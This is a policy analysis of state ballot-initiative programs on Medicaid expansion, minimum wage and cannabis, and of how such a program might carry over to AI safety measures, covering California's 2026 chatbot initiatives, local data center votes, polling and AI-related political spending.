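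All seven of the program's Medicaid expansions are in force. The adult-use cannabis laws that voters have approved since 2012 are also in force, except South Dakota's, but some have lost important parts. Ohio's law would still be included in a count of laws in force, even though the legislature cut home growing and made it a crime again to bring home cannabis bought legally in another state. The legislature also removed protections for cannabis users in housing, employment and organ donation, as Trela describes.

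### The cost per person enrolled in Missouri

Dividing a winning Medicaid campaign's spending by the number of people covered through the expansion gives a cost per person. In Missouri, supporters of the 2020 measure spent $10,528,767 through September 3, 2020, including donated goods and services, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Amendment 2, Medicaid Expansion Initiative (August 2020)*. In June 2026, 364,443 adults had coverage through the expansion, according to the Missouri Department of Social Services (2026).

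$10,528,767 ÷ 364,443 = $28.89 per person enrolled

A separate count by the Missouri Department of Social Services found 347,827 enrollees in mid-May, which would make the cost $30.27.

This calculation assumes that without the vote Missouri would still not have expanded Medicaid. The legislature's record supports that assumption. *Yes! to Medicaid Expansion in Missouri*, an evaluation by Roncaglione, Marchant and colleagues commissioned by a Missouri health foundation, reports that no expansion bill reached the floor of either chamber between 2012 and 2014, and that bills introduced in 2015, 2017 and 2018 also failed. Even after voters approved expansion, a House committee voted 20 to nine against a bill to fund it, and the Senate voted 20 to 14 against funding.

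When Maine voted in November 2017, 19 states had not adopted expansion. Seven of them did so by initiative. Of the other 12, only two have since expanded through their legislatures: Virginia in 2018 (Truthout, *Voters Expand Medicaid While Defeating GOP House That Tried to Destroy It*) and North Carolina in 2023. Over nine years, that is a base rate of roughly 2% per state per year.

The next table applies that rate, and some higher ones, to the six years after Missouri's vote.

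| Yearly chance that legislators would have acted | Chance of expansion by mid-2026 without the vote | Expected enrollment due to the vote | Campaign spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 364,443 | $29 |
| 2% | 11% | 322,800 | $33 |
| 5% | 26% | 267,900 | $39 |
| 10% | 47% | 193,700 | $54 |

The adjustment has a fairly small effect on the cost. Even if Missouri's legislators had been five times as likely to act as the base rate suggests, the cost would be only $54.

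A bigger uncertainty is how many enrollees would otherwise have been uninsured. McBride's *Missouri Medicaid November 2025 Update* shows that enrollment among low-income parents and people with disabilities fell as the expansion group grew. Some people may have moved between categories, and others would have had private insurance. If half the enrollees would have been covered anyway, the 2% estimate doubles to about $65 per newly insured person.

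The calculation also uses a campaign that won, while a donor to the whole program pays for defeats too. Adding the $9.7 million that supporters spent on the losing Montana campaign raises the unadjusted Missouri figure from $29 to about $56. The $190 per person in the earlier small-state example was higher mainly because that measure would have reached far fewer people than Missouri's did.

A monthly count misses people who had coverage earlier but no longer do. Across all types of Medicaid, more than 300,000 Missourians lost coverage within a year, 92% of them for procedural reasons such as missing forms, according to KCUR's *Missouri dropped hundreds of thousands of Medicaid patients because of paperwork problems* (2026). The expansion has therefore covered many more people over time than in any one month.

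The Fairness Project can claim only part of the credit for this. The state hospital association and its political committee gave almost $3.9 million, more than a third of the total. The Fairness Project was also among the five largest donors, and it lent staff to the campaign until permanent employees arrived. Roncaglione and colleagues found that participants considered the national groups' experience essential, though some wished those groups had relied more on local expertise. Participants also thought the campaign could not have succeeded without money from inside the state.

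### Did the program cover a million people?

The Fairness Project says on its website that over one million people can now get health care through its work to expand Medicaid. The table compares the group's figure for each state with the latest available enrollment.

| State | Fairness Project's figure | Enrolled through expansion | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 275,000 | 364,443 | June 2026 |
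| Oklahoma | 200,000 | 236,428 | May 2025 |
| Utah | 150,000 | 71,996 | June 2025 |
| Idaho | 90,000 | No recent count found | – |
| Nebraska | 90,000 | No recent count found | – |
| Maine | 70,000 | 112,000 | Published May 2025 |
| South Dakota | 40,000 | 29,843 | July 2025 |

The Oklahoma, Utah and South Dakota counts come from ACA Signups' *ACA Medicaid expansion enrollment still over 20 million (updated)* (2025), and Maine's comes from KFF's *Medicaid in Maine* (2025).

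Enrollment in the five states with counts totals about 815,000. Adding the group's figures for Idaho and Nebraska, if they are right, brings the total to about 995,000, or about 967,000 with the lower Maine count of 84,000 from MECEP's *How MaineCare is helping more Mainers afford health care*. So the program probably covers slightly fewer than a million people at any one time, but has almost certainly covered more than a million since 2019. The claim is reasonable, although the state estimates behind it were sometimes far off. On its page, the group credits Utah's measure with winning coverage for more than twice as many people as the state has enrolled.

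The claim on the group's website to have changed 23 million lives is harder to interpret. The group's published figures include 2.6 million Coloradans who gained a right to paid family leave and 5.6 million women of reproductive age in states where it helped secure abortion rights. Many of these people will never use those rights. Someone who could take family leave but never does would count as one life changed, the same as someone who starts receiving insulin through Medicaid.

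### Medicaid and deaths

Researchers have mostly studied the effect of Medicaid expansion on deaths by comparing states that expanded with states that did not. The comparison is difficult because only some low-income adults gain coverage and few die in any year. In *The Effect of Health Insurance on Mortality* (2019), Black, Hollingsworth and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. They also showed that death rates in the two groups of states had been diverging before the expansion, and that the data then available were inadequate for reliably detecting an effect of plausible size.

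Later studies used records on individuals. *Medicaid and Mortality* (2021), by Miller, Johnson and Wherry, linked a large census survey to death records and followed adults aged 55 to 64 who had low incomes or had not finished high school. Annual mortality in this group fell by 9.4% in expansion states relative to the others. The paper estimated that states' refusal to expand had led to about 15,600 deaths over four years.

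The largest study, *Saved by Medicaid* (Wyse and Meyer, 2025), linked the 2010 census to tax records to follow 37 million low-income adults of all working ages. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a method because it gave a striking result. Expansion raised Medicaid enrollment by 12 percentage points and reduced deaths in the whole low-income group by 2.5%. If the entire benefit went to the new enrollees, their risk of dying fell by about 21% (2.5 ÷ 12).

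The 9.4% and 2.5% estimates are closer than they look, because the first covers only people near retirement age. Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin's *Health Insurance and Mortality* (2021) also found fewer deaths in an experiment in which the Internal Revenue Service sent letters about insurance to randomly selected households that had paid a penalty for being uninsured. Among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64, there was one fewer death for every 1,648 people who were sent a letter. That study covered insurance in general, not just Medicaid. A study of Oregon's 2008 lottery for Medicaid places found no significant effect on deaths, but it was too small to detect a modest one.

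The evidence that Medicaid expansion saves lives is now fairly strong, though the size of the effect is less certain. Expansion costs taxpayers far more than any ballot campaign costs its donors. Wyse and Meyer estimate the government's cost at $5.4 million per life saved, or $179,000 per year of life saved.

### Higher minimum wages and jobs

Economists disagree more about the minimum wage. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), by Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, examined 138 state increases between 1979 and 2016. It compared the number of jobs that disappeared below each new minimum with the number of extra jobs that appeared at or just above it. Over five years the two numbers were nearly equal, which suggests employers raised pay without cutting many jobs.

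Neumark and Shirley reached a less favorable conclusion in *Myth or Measurement* (2022). They collected the preferred estimates from American minimum-wage studies published since 1992 and found that 79% showed employment falling as the minimum rose. The evidence of job losses was stronger for teenagers and people with less education.

Dube and Zipperer's *Own-Wage Elasticity* (2024) compares the job losses from minimum wage increases with the gains in pay. Across 72 published studies, the median estimate was that each 1% rise in affected workers' average wage reduced their employment by 0.13%. A 10% raise would therefore eliminate about 1.3% of their jobs, and their combined earnings would still rise by more than 8%.

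These reviews are compatible, because most estimates can be negative while the typical one is small. Researchers still disagree about which studies deserve the most weight and whether past results apply to much higher minimums. Cengiz and colleagues studied increases that set minimums of up to 59% of a state's median wage, and a $15 minimum in a low-wage state could exceed that share.

Researchers disagree about whether California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers, which the legislature created, reduced employment. Clemens, Edwards and Meer estimated in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (2025) that it had reduced the industry's employment in the state by about 18,000 jobs, or roughly 3%. Reich and Sosinskiy found no job losses in *Sectoral Wage-Setting in California* (2024). A sponsor proposing a $15 minimum can cite good evidence that the workers as a group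 will earn more, but it shouldn't promise that nobody will lose a job.

The Fairness Project also says its measures have brought workers $30 billion. Checking that figure would require an estimate of what employers would have paid anyway, and the group's website gives no calculation.

### Legal cannabis, arrests and health

Legalization reduces cannabis arrests. *Impacts of Marijuana Legalization in Colorado* (2021), a report by the state's Division of Criminal Justice, found that they fell by 68% there between 2012 and 2019, from 13,225 to 4,290. Black residents were still about twice as likely as white residents to be arrested for cannabis offenses. Colorado's figures alone can't separate the effect of legalization from that of other changes in policing. However, *Is Recreational Marijuana a Gateway to Harder Drug Use and Crime?* (2021), by Sabia, Dave and colleagues, compared states and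 also found fewer drug arrests after legalization. Adults used more cannabis, but the paper found little evidence of increases in hard drug use or violent crime.

The evidence on health is mixed. Zellers and colleagues (2023) studied more than 4,000 adult twins. They could compare siblings with the same upbringing and similar or identical genes when only one lived in a state where cannabis was legal. That twin used cannabis more often but was no more likely to have a cannabis use disorder, and had slightly fewer symptoms of alcohol problems. Few participants were heavy users, so the study could have missed harm to them.

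*State Cannabis Legalization and Psychosis-Related Health Care Utilization* (Elser et al., 2023) used insurance claims from more than 63 million people and found no significant increase in psychosis diagnoses. But its data ended in 2017, when few states had retail shops and many of those shops were new.

Roads may have become less safe after cannabis legalization. *Changes in Traffic Crash Rates After Legalization of Marijuana* (Farmer, Monfort and Woods, 2022) compared western states and found that injury crashes rose by 5.8% after legalization and the start of retail sales. State results ranged from a 7% fall to an 18% rise, and the change in fatal crashes was not statistically significant.

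Better data would not settle whether legalizing cannabis has been good on balance, because the answer depends partly on how one weighs fewer arrests and adults' freedom to use the drug against more frequent use and possibly more crashes.

### Did the votes protect Medicaid in Congress?

Kelly Hall argues that each new expansion state helps protect Medicaid in Congress because it makes Medicaid more popular. "Medicaid has a broader and broader appeal the more people that are on it," she told Politico in September 2025, in a quotation collected by the Fairness Project. The ballot program can't have helped defeat the Senate's last serious attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act, which failed in July 2017, because the first state in the program, Maine, did not vote until that November.

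The 2025 budget law is a better test. Republicans considered cutting the 90% federal match but kept it. Senator Rick Scott of Florida proposed a lower rate for some future enrollees, then withdrew the amendment because he lacked the votes. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote in The New York Times in May 2025 that Congress should not cut Medicaid, noting that Missouri's voters had chosen to expand it. His article is the clearest sign that a ballot measure influenced a Republican in Washington.

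Hawley then voted for the bill, which the Congressional Budget Office expected to reduce federal Medicaid spending by about $911 billion over ten years. The seven states that expanded by initiative had 13 Republican senators, and all but Susan Collins of Maine voted yes. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, so one more Republican vote against it would have defeated it.

At most, the program helped protect the federal match. Even that is uncertain, because 33 of the 40 expansion states had expanded Medicaid without one of the program's initiatives, and their senators and governors had the same reasons to defend the match as those in the other seven.

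The law's new restrictions mainly affect the people the ballot program covered. From January 1, 2027, adults in the expansion group must generally report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, and states must check their eligibility more often. Nebraska planned to start the work requirement on May 1, 2026, according to Georgetown CCF's *New State-by-State Medicaid and CHIP Tracker Shows Declining Enrollment* (2026). National expansion enrollment had already fallen 2% in the first half of 2025.

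Arkansas tried a similar work requirement in 2018, and more than 18,000 people lost coverage before a judge stopped it. Sommers and colleagues (2019) found in a survey that employment in the affected age group did not rise. If the new requirement has a similar effect, the program's enrollment will fall well below a million.

A state constitution offers limited protection from this. Missouri's amendment bans extra burdens and defines eligibility by federal law as it stood on January 1, 2019. But Congress can refuse to pay for people who don't meet the new conditions. Lawyers could argue that Missouri must then cover them with its own money, but the state's courts haven't decided that question.

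Constitutional protection can also make legislators more worried about future federal cuts, because they can't drop the program to save money. In Oklahoma, Senate leader Lonnie Paxton wants voters to move expansion from the constitution into ordinary law, according to *Pro Tem Paxton hopes to revive effort to put Medicaid expansion* (Taylor, 2026).

### The federal minimum wage and cannabis law

Congress last voted to raise the federal minimum wage in 2007, a few months after six states had approved increases by ballot. The state votes may have helped, but Democrats had also just won control of both chambers. Since then, voters have approved many more state increases, but the federal minimum has not risen above $7.25.

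State victories could even reduce the pressure on Congress, because workers who already earn $15 gain nothing from a lower federal minimum wage. Hawley is again a modest counterexample. In June 2025, seven months after Missouri approved a $15 minimum, he and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced a bill for a $15 federal minimum. It has not become law.

Cannabis votes have had a more direct effect on federal policy. In 2013, after Colorado and Washington legalized adult use, the Justice Department told prosecutors to give low priority to cases in states with effective regulation. The Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2018, but state markets continued to grow. Since late 2014, Congress has also barred the department from spending money to interfere with state medical cannabis programs.

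State medical cannabis programs later became part of the legal case for loosening the federal ban. A drug can't leave Schedule I on medical grounds unless it has an accepted medical use. In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services concluded that cannabis has one, partly because more than 30,000 health care providers were authorized to recommend it to over six million registered patients under state and territorial programs. Voters had created about half of the state programs.

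The Justice Department's April 2026 order on medical cannabis relies on those programs even more directly, because a product's federal status now depends on a state license. Moving all cannabis to Schedule III, which the Drug Enforcement Administration is still considering, would not make state adult-use markets federally legal.

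## AI on the ballot in 2025 and 2026

In California, sponsors filed at least five initiatives on AI for the 2026 election. The sponsors of the best funded one, a measure on children and chatbots, dropped it less than five weeks after it was announced. The AI-related measures that reached voters in November 2026 were local ones about data centers, which house the computers AI runs on.

### Two rival chatbot measures

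In 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents and lobbies on children's safety, sponsored a California bill on companion chatbots, AI systems that hold humanlike conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user. The bill, *AB 1064* (2025), would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversation. Lobbyists for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and for other technology companies opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*.

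Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He signed a milder bill by state senator Steve Padilla, which requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

Common Sense Media promised to return to the legislature in 2026, but it also filed an initiative on October 22. According to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*, the initiative would have kept minors off certain chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day and set damages for harm caused by chatbots or social media.

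OpenAI filed its own initiative on December 5. According to CalMatters, it largely repeated the law Newsom had just signed. Each initiative provided that if both passed, only the one with more yes votes would take effect. Many voters who wanted some protection for children would presumably have voted for both, so OpenAI's version could have blocked the stricter one by getting slightly more votes. Critics called the filing manipulative.

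Neither measure was certain to reach the ballot. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) counts 2,152 initiatives submitted in the state since 1911. Of these, 19% qualified for the ballot and voters approved 35% of those that qualified, so about one in 15 of the initiatives submitted became law.

### The merger

On January 9, 2026, the two sponsors announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI pledged $10 million to advance it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*.

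Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. The nonprofit's founder, James Steyer, said he would use any strategy that got protections into law. He added that he would rather the legislature act quickly, because "that would save us a lot of money from running a ballot initiative," as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Lehane hoped the measure would be a model for other states.

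The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (California Attorney General, 2026) would have required companies to estimate each user's age, assess the risks to children every year, offer parental controls and pay for independent audits. It would have banned targeted advertising to children. Companies would also have had to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human or encouraging a child to rely on them alone for emotional support. The attorney general could have sought up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if it was willful.

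To reach this agreement, Common Sense Media gave up the school smartphone ban, the ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation, and its proposed right for families to sue.

The measure would have amended an ordinary California code, and Ballotpedia lists it as a statute. Some press reports said it would amend the state constitution, and Padilla objected that this would make it too hard to update. His concern still partly applied to the statute, because legislators could have changed it only by a two-thirds vote in each house, and only in ways that furthered its purposes. Those terms were less strict than California's usual requirement of another popular vote to amend an initiative, but stricter than the simple majority needed to amend most laws.

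### Why the sponsors stopped

Two groups that had sponsored earlier AI laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, sent lawmakers a letter opposing the measure. One of their objections, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, was that it defined "severe harm" too narrowly. The definition covered only significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, so a company assessing its risks could have ignored a child's mental distress. Other provisions covered some psychological harms, including eating disorders and emotional dependence, but the risk assessments and alerts to parents depended on the narrow definition.

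Critics also objected to the measure's limits on lawsuits. It kept the existing right to sue under Padilla's law, but only the attorney general could have enforced the new rules. The text protected individual families' right to sue under other state laws but did not extend that protection to class actions.

John Bennett, who directs CITED, complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates who had been lobbying alongside him. He was also puzzled that the initiative was already a compromise with the company it would regulate, since advocates usually write a very strong initiative and use it to bargain with legislators.

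On February 12, Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, and Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with the measure. They said a broad coalition had been ready to fight it. But the sponsors had not fully withdrawn the measure, and in March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other groups wrote to OpenAI demanding that it do so. In the letter, described by EPIC (2026), they noted that at least seven families had sued the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT.

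The campaign committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, caused a separate dispute over disclosure. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI* summarizes San Francisco Standard reporting that people involved in the coalition were surprised to learn OpenAI was paying for it. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state campaign filing, had already publicly disclosed the sponsorship in January by including the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in the committee's name, but few people check such filings before joining a coalition.

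### What the legislature passed

Padilla and two Assembly members, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, took up the issue in the legislature that spring with support from Common Sense Media. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), says the new bills were intended to build on the initiative's framework, including its age checks, risk assessments and audits. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless lawmakers removed some of the burdens on companies.

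The final bill, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4 (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). Newsom signed it on September 10, with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

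| | Merged initiative | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on a child's time with a chatbot | Parents could set them | On by default; only a parent can change them |
| Independent audits | Yes, with reports to the attorney general | Yes, with findings sent to the attorney general |
| Excessive flattery | Not mentioned | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Families' right to sue under the new rules | No | Yes, over crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings and harmful outputs |
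| Later changes by the legislature | Two-thirds vote in each house | Simple majority |

Families got a stronger law than the one OpenAI and Common Sense Media had planned to put to voters. It is hard to say how much the initiative contributed. It supplied part of the law's framework and brought OpenAI, which had opposed the 2025 bill, into negotiations over a new one. But Newsom had already committed in his veto message to working on a bill in 2026. The threat of a popular vote can't have counted for much by the summer either, since the state's recommended date for submitting signatures was April 17. Legislators strengthened families' right to sue without the pressure of an initiative.

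### The other California filings

The other three initiatives dealt with AI companies' power and structure. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity proposed a state board that could reverse a research charity's conversion into a for-profit company. The measure would have applied to conversions since the start of 2024, including OpenAI's, according to Ballotpedia.

Alexander Oldham filed two more on December 1. One would have created a commission to review whether AI companies were keeping their promises to serve the public. The other, which came closest to what people usually mean by AI safety, would have set up an independent AI Safety Commission with the power to license, audit and fine AI companies and to refuse permission to expand a system's capabilities. Each company would have needed a plan for monitoring its AI and shutting it down.

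Only local measures appear in coverage of AI in the November elections, so none of the three seems to have reached the ballot. Californians have therefore never voted on a proposal like Oldham's, and the chatbot case is little guide to how they would respond to one.

### Forty-one local votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The table is based on Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*.

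| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Popular vote on large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
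| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Opening land to data centers | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada | Rejected |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Rejected |
| Review of certain developments | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

The exception is the last row, where voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement that would have covered data centers and other projects.

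The 40-to-1 result is weaker evidence of broad opposition than it appears. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, including four in the town of Wilmington, and nine of the 41 were non-binding. Places where a project is unpopular are also more likely to hold a vote on it. Even so, six earlier local votes in 2026 had gone the same way. Bonatesta does not report campaign spending, so it is unclear who paid for these measures or whether any national group helped.

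The measures deal with land, electricity, water and public money. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, voters must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over half a million gallons of water daily. In Perry, Ohio, developers of very large data centers must offer the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. Someone who uses AI every day and doesn't worry about its risks could vote for either measure to protect the local water supply or keep electricity bills down.

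The measures also do little about the most advanced AI systems. A township can keep a data center off its own land, but the developer can build elsewhere, and zoning rules don't affect how a company tests a new model. Some voters may have been worried about more than local data centers. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a major or crucial influence on their vote, but the question combined the two subjects, so the result can't separate worries about AI from worries about a nearby data center.

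### Support for safety rules in polls

Two weeks before the election, a poll asked about AI safety more directly. Between October 19 and 22, the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt's firm, Inquire, questioned just over 500 likely voters in each of two states, Iowa and Ohio. The margin of error was 4.4 points in both. The firm's memo does not disclose who paid for the poll, according to *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026).

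| Question | Iowa | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands | 94% | 93% |
| Strengthen parental controls | 90% | 93% |
| Require government safety testing before release | 85% | 87% |
| Require chatbots to say they are AI | 81% | 85% |
| Pass reasonable safety measures, even if the US is not always first in the AI race | 67% | 67% |
| Put innovation first, with fewer rules | 24% | 26% |

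The last two rows were alternatives in a single question. Republicans also preferred safety measures, by 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio.

Sponsors should be cautious about these numbers, because few people would oppose "reasonable" measures or want dangerous AI in enemy hands. In the question that mentioned a cost, support for safety measures was about 20 points lower than support for safety testing, and even that question did not include the arguments a well-funded opponent would make. In California, an $18 minimum wage had 67% support a year before voters rejected it as Proposition 32.

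Surprisingly, bans on chatbots giving self-harm instructions and on chatbot relationships with minors were the least popular of the ten proposals, with 73% to 77% support, though harm to children is the AI issue on which California's legislators were nearly unanimous. Some voters may have disliked the word "ban" or thought parents should decide.

Opinion can be much more divided when a question doesn't propose a rule. In summer 2025, Klaus and colleagues asked Californians how concerned they were about family members using AI for social companionship. 46% were very or somewhat concerned, and 43% were not concerned.

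### Spending on the 2026 elections

Most of the political money spent on AI in 2026 went toward congressional races. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts but can't give directly to candidates, had spent $72.3 million by November 6. Groups that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Some of the money for stricter rules came from donors worried about catastrophic risks, and some came from groups backed by teachers' unions and Democratic donors, whose main concern is the power of AI companies.

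Leading the Future, the main network on the industry's side, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It wants a single federal law to override state AI rules. Brockman funded this campaign against state regulation in the same year that OpenAI endorsed Adam's Law.

The rival Public First network has close ties to Anthropic, another leading AI developer. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network. The $40 million does not belong in the election total because Anthropic stipulated that its donations to the nonprofit could not go toward elections, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

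The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in New York City. The networks became more cautious as opinion turned against data centers. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered that November. Most of Public First's Democratic candidates won, and most of its Republican candidates lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so these results are weak evidence of whether the money or the issue changed any votes.

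Both networks intend to keep spending, and Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election. Neither has announced a ballot measure, and no statewide AI initiative for 2027 or 2028 has surfaced in the coverage of the 2026 votes. But the California sponsors filed their initiatives 11 to 13 months before the election, and on that schedule measures for November 2028 would not appear until late 2027. Three local votes are due in December 2026: two on data center bonds in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one on a ban in Mandan, North Dakota.

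## Which features carry over to AI safety measures

No organization has yet run a ballot program on AI safety. A donor who wanted to start one could copy most of the organization and methods of the Medicaid, minimum wage and cannabis programs. Designing similar measures would be harder, because AI safety rules lack some of the features that made the earlier policies easy to explain and worth repeating across states.

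### Sponsor, polls, template and defense

A permanent national sponsor would be as useful for AI safety measures as it is for these programs. Petition firms, election lawyers and pollsters sell the same services to any campaign, and the sponsor's staff can remember from one campaign to the next which of them did good work.

Early polling carries over too, but sponsors should put less trust in a good result, because few people have thought much about rules for AI, whereas most have some idea what a higher minimum wage would do. Klaus and colleagues note that Californians who are unsure about an initiative tend to vote no. A useful poll would therefore name the likely backers and present the opponents' best arguments before asking how people would vote.

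The tested legal template carries over in part. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. A sponsor could therefore start from an existing text, but no campaign has tried that text on voters. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports no federal challenge to the California and New York laws, so they have not been tested in such a case either. The firm considers Illinois's law more open to challenge because that law requires an annual outside audit.

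AI safety measures also need a budget for defense, and it should be larger than for Medicaid measures. Medicaid sponsors mostly had to worry about state legislators. An AI measure could also face a technology company and the federal government in court, as Colorado's 2024 AI law did. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over that law, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026 (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Colorado replaced the law in May, before any judge had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

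Even well-funded sponsors can't always defend their measure in court. In 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California initiative could not appeal a federal ruling against it after state officials declined to do so. A measure's survival may therefore depend on the state's attorney general. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, who have been more willing to regulate AI, gained that office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. Of those five states, only Ohio allows initiatives.

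### Partners, message, beneficiaries and donors

The use of local partners carries over in part. Idaho's sheriffs and hospitals could explain what Medicaid expansion would do for their county, but few people in a rural county could explain what safety tests on a model in San Francisco would do for theirs. The groups that fought data centers in 2026 are organized and have just won nearly all their votes, but rules on model testing would not lower electricity bills. Child protection is the exception, since parents, teachers and pediatricians live everywhere.

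Voters can state some AI policies in one sentence, but that sentence leaves out more of the policy than it would for a minimum wage increase. "Raise the minimum wage to $15" is nearly the whole policy. "Make companies test their most powerful AI and publish the results" doesn't specify which companies, which dangers or what happens after a bad result, and opponents would readily fill in those details themselves.

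Most AI safety measures lack the visible beneficiaries that Medicaid expansion had. The Medicaid campaigns could point to a cashier without insurance, but when a rule prevents a catastrophe, nobody can name the people it saved. This would also matter after the election, because people who have Medicaid notice when legislators try to take it away, while hardly anyone would notice a weaker rule on incident reports. Child protection is again an exception, because bereaved families have spoken publicly and California named its 2026 chatbot law after a teenager who died.

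AI safety measures also have an interested group able to pay for them, but it is an awkward ally. Hospitals gain when Medicaid expands, while the richest groups interested in AI rules are the companies that would have to obey them. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, together with executives and investors, gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of that money supported regulation. A company might also pay for a measure it could accept, as OpenAI did with the California chatbot initiative, but voters and advocates would have reason to ask what the company had left out. The other possible donors are philanthropists who fear catastrophic risks. A program they funded would depend on very few people, as the early cannabis campaigns did on George Soros and Peter Lewis.

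### Support from voters and legislators

Bipartisan support carries over, at least in polls, where both Republicans and Democrats favor safety rules. But legislators also support such rules, which weakens the case for a ballot measure. Medicaid expansion went to voters because legislatures had refused it, in some states for years. By contrast, the Illinois House passed its frontier AI bill unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A sponsor may spend millions on an initiative to pass a similar law that a legislature would have passed anyway.

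An initiative, which a governor cannot veto, is more useful for a rule that voters want but politicians won't enact. California may have had such a rule in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, the milder law now in force.

### Benefits that do not add up

Each state's Medicaid expansion or minimum wage law helps that state's residents, so a sponsor can add the wins together. Idaho's Medicaid expansion covered nobody in Nebraska, for example, so Nebraska's campaign had just as much left to achieve.

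A frontier developer usually trains one model and offers it in every state. If California requires the company to publish a safety plan, people in Ohio can read it too. OpenAI has said the three state laws "are beginning to create a de facto national framework," and on the day of the Illinois House vote it released a voluntary governance plan designed to match them, according to Crowell & Moring.

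A copy of these laws in a fourth state would add little except a backup in case the others were struck down or repealed. Suppose each law has a 20% chance of being struck down in court or repealed in its own state, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one remains in force is 80% with one law, 96% with two and 99.2% with three. A fourth raises it to 99.84%, a gain of less than one percentage point. This probably overstates the fourth law's value, because some risks are shared. For example, a federal statute that overrode one of the laws would override all four.

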